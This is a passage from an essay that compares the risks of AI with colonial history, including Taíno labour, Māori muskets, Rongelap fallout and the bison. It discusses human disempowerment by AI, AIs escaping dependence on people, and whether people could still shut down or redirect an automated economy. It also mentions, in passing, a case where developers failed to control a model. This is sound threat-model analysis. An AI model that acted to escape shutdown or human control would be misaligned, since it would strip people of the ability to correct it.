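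Another objection is that the analogy makes people feel helpless. In this view, colonisers had already decided to eliminate Native peoples, so nothing the victims did could have mattered, whereas people can still decide what AI becomes. This is right about AI but too simple about colonisation. Colonisers had many aims, and what weaker groups did sometimes mattered a great deal. For example, Samoan chiefs and their patrols helped keep influenza out of American Samoa.

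### Where the comparison holds

The comparison is most useful for harm that nobody intends. Three features of the historical cases have fairly close counterparts.

If AI became much more capable than people, the difference in power could be greater than in any of those cases. Māori tribes that fell behind in the arms race could catch up by buying muskets. People could likewise use AI to defend their interests, but only if the AI acts in those interests. For now the difference in power is hypothetical, since people can still switch AI systems off.

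**People can recognize harm too late.** Doctors found the first thyroid nodules among the Rongelap children nine years after the fallout. Humanity's gradual loss of influence to AI could be harder to notice than an illness, particularly if incomes were rising.

**Decisions about AI are scattered** among many companies and governments, as decisions about hunting and trade were among hide hunters and musket traders. This is probably the closest parallel, because it doesn't depend on what goals AI systems have or how intelligent they become.

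### Where it breaks down

The biggest difference is that people build and train AI. The Taíno had no chance to shape the Spaniards before they arrived, whereas developers can test a model, change it or decide not to release it. This is a great advantage, but it doesn't guarantee control over what the model does, as Anthropic found in Philadelphia. Most people also have no part in making AI. For someone in Nairobi or Manila, the decisions of a few American and Chinese companies may be almost as remote as the choice of a nuclear test site was for the people of Rongelap.

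**AI also currently depends on people** for chips, electricity and repairs, but this protects people less than it seems to. The settlers on Hispaniola needed Taíno workers and still worked them to death. AI's dependence would also end if machines could run the whole supply chain, which is why the closed loop of automated firms in *TASRA* matters. Critch and Russell propose an institution that would regularly check whether people could still shut down or redirect the automated economy.

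**The arguments about AI harm include no counterpart to immunity.** Many people in the Americas died because they had not caught smallpox as children and so lacked immunity. Kulveit and colleagues write of "cultural antibodies" against new kinds of manipulation, meaning habits such as distrusting spam. People do learn such habits, but the metaphor doesn't apply to losing income or farmland. The death rates of the colonial epidemics therefore can't be used to predict deaths from AI. The destruction of the bison is a better comparison, because it happened through competition for something people lived on.

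Finally, **the weaker party can prepare**. People have publicly debated the possible dangers of AI for years, whereas the people of Apia got their warning on the same ship as the virus. But a warning helps only if someone has the authority to act on it, as Poyer did because he could close his harbour to every ship. No single government has the authority to block AI worldwide.
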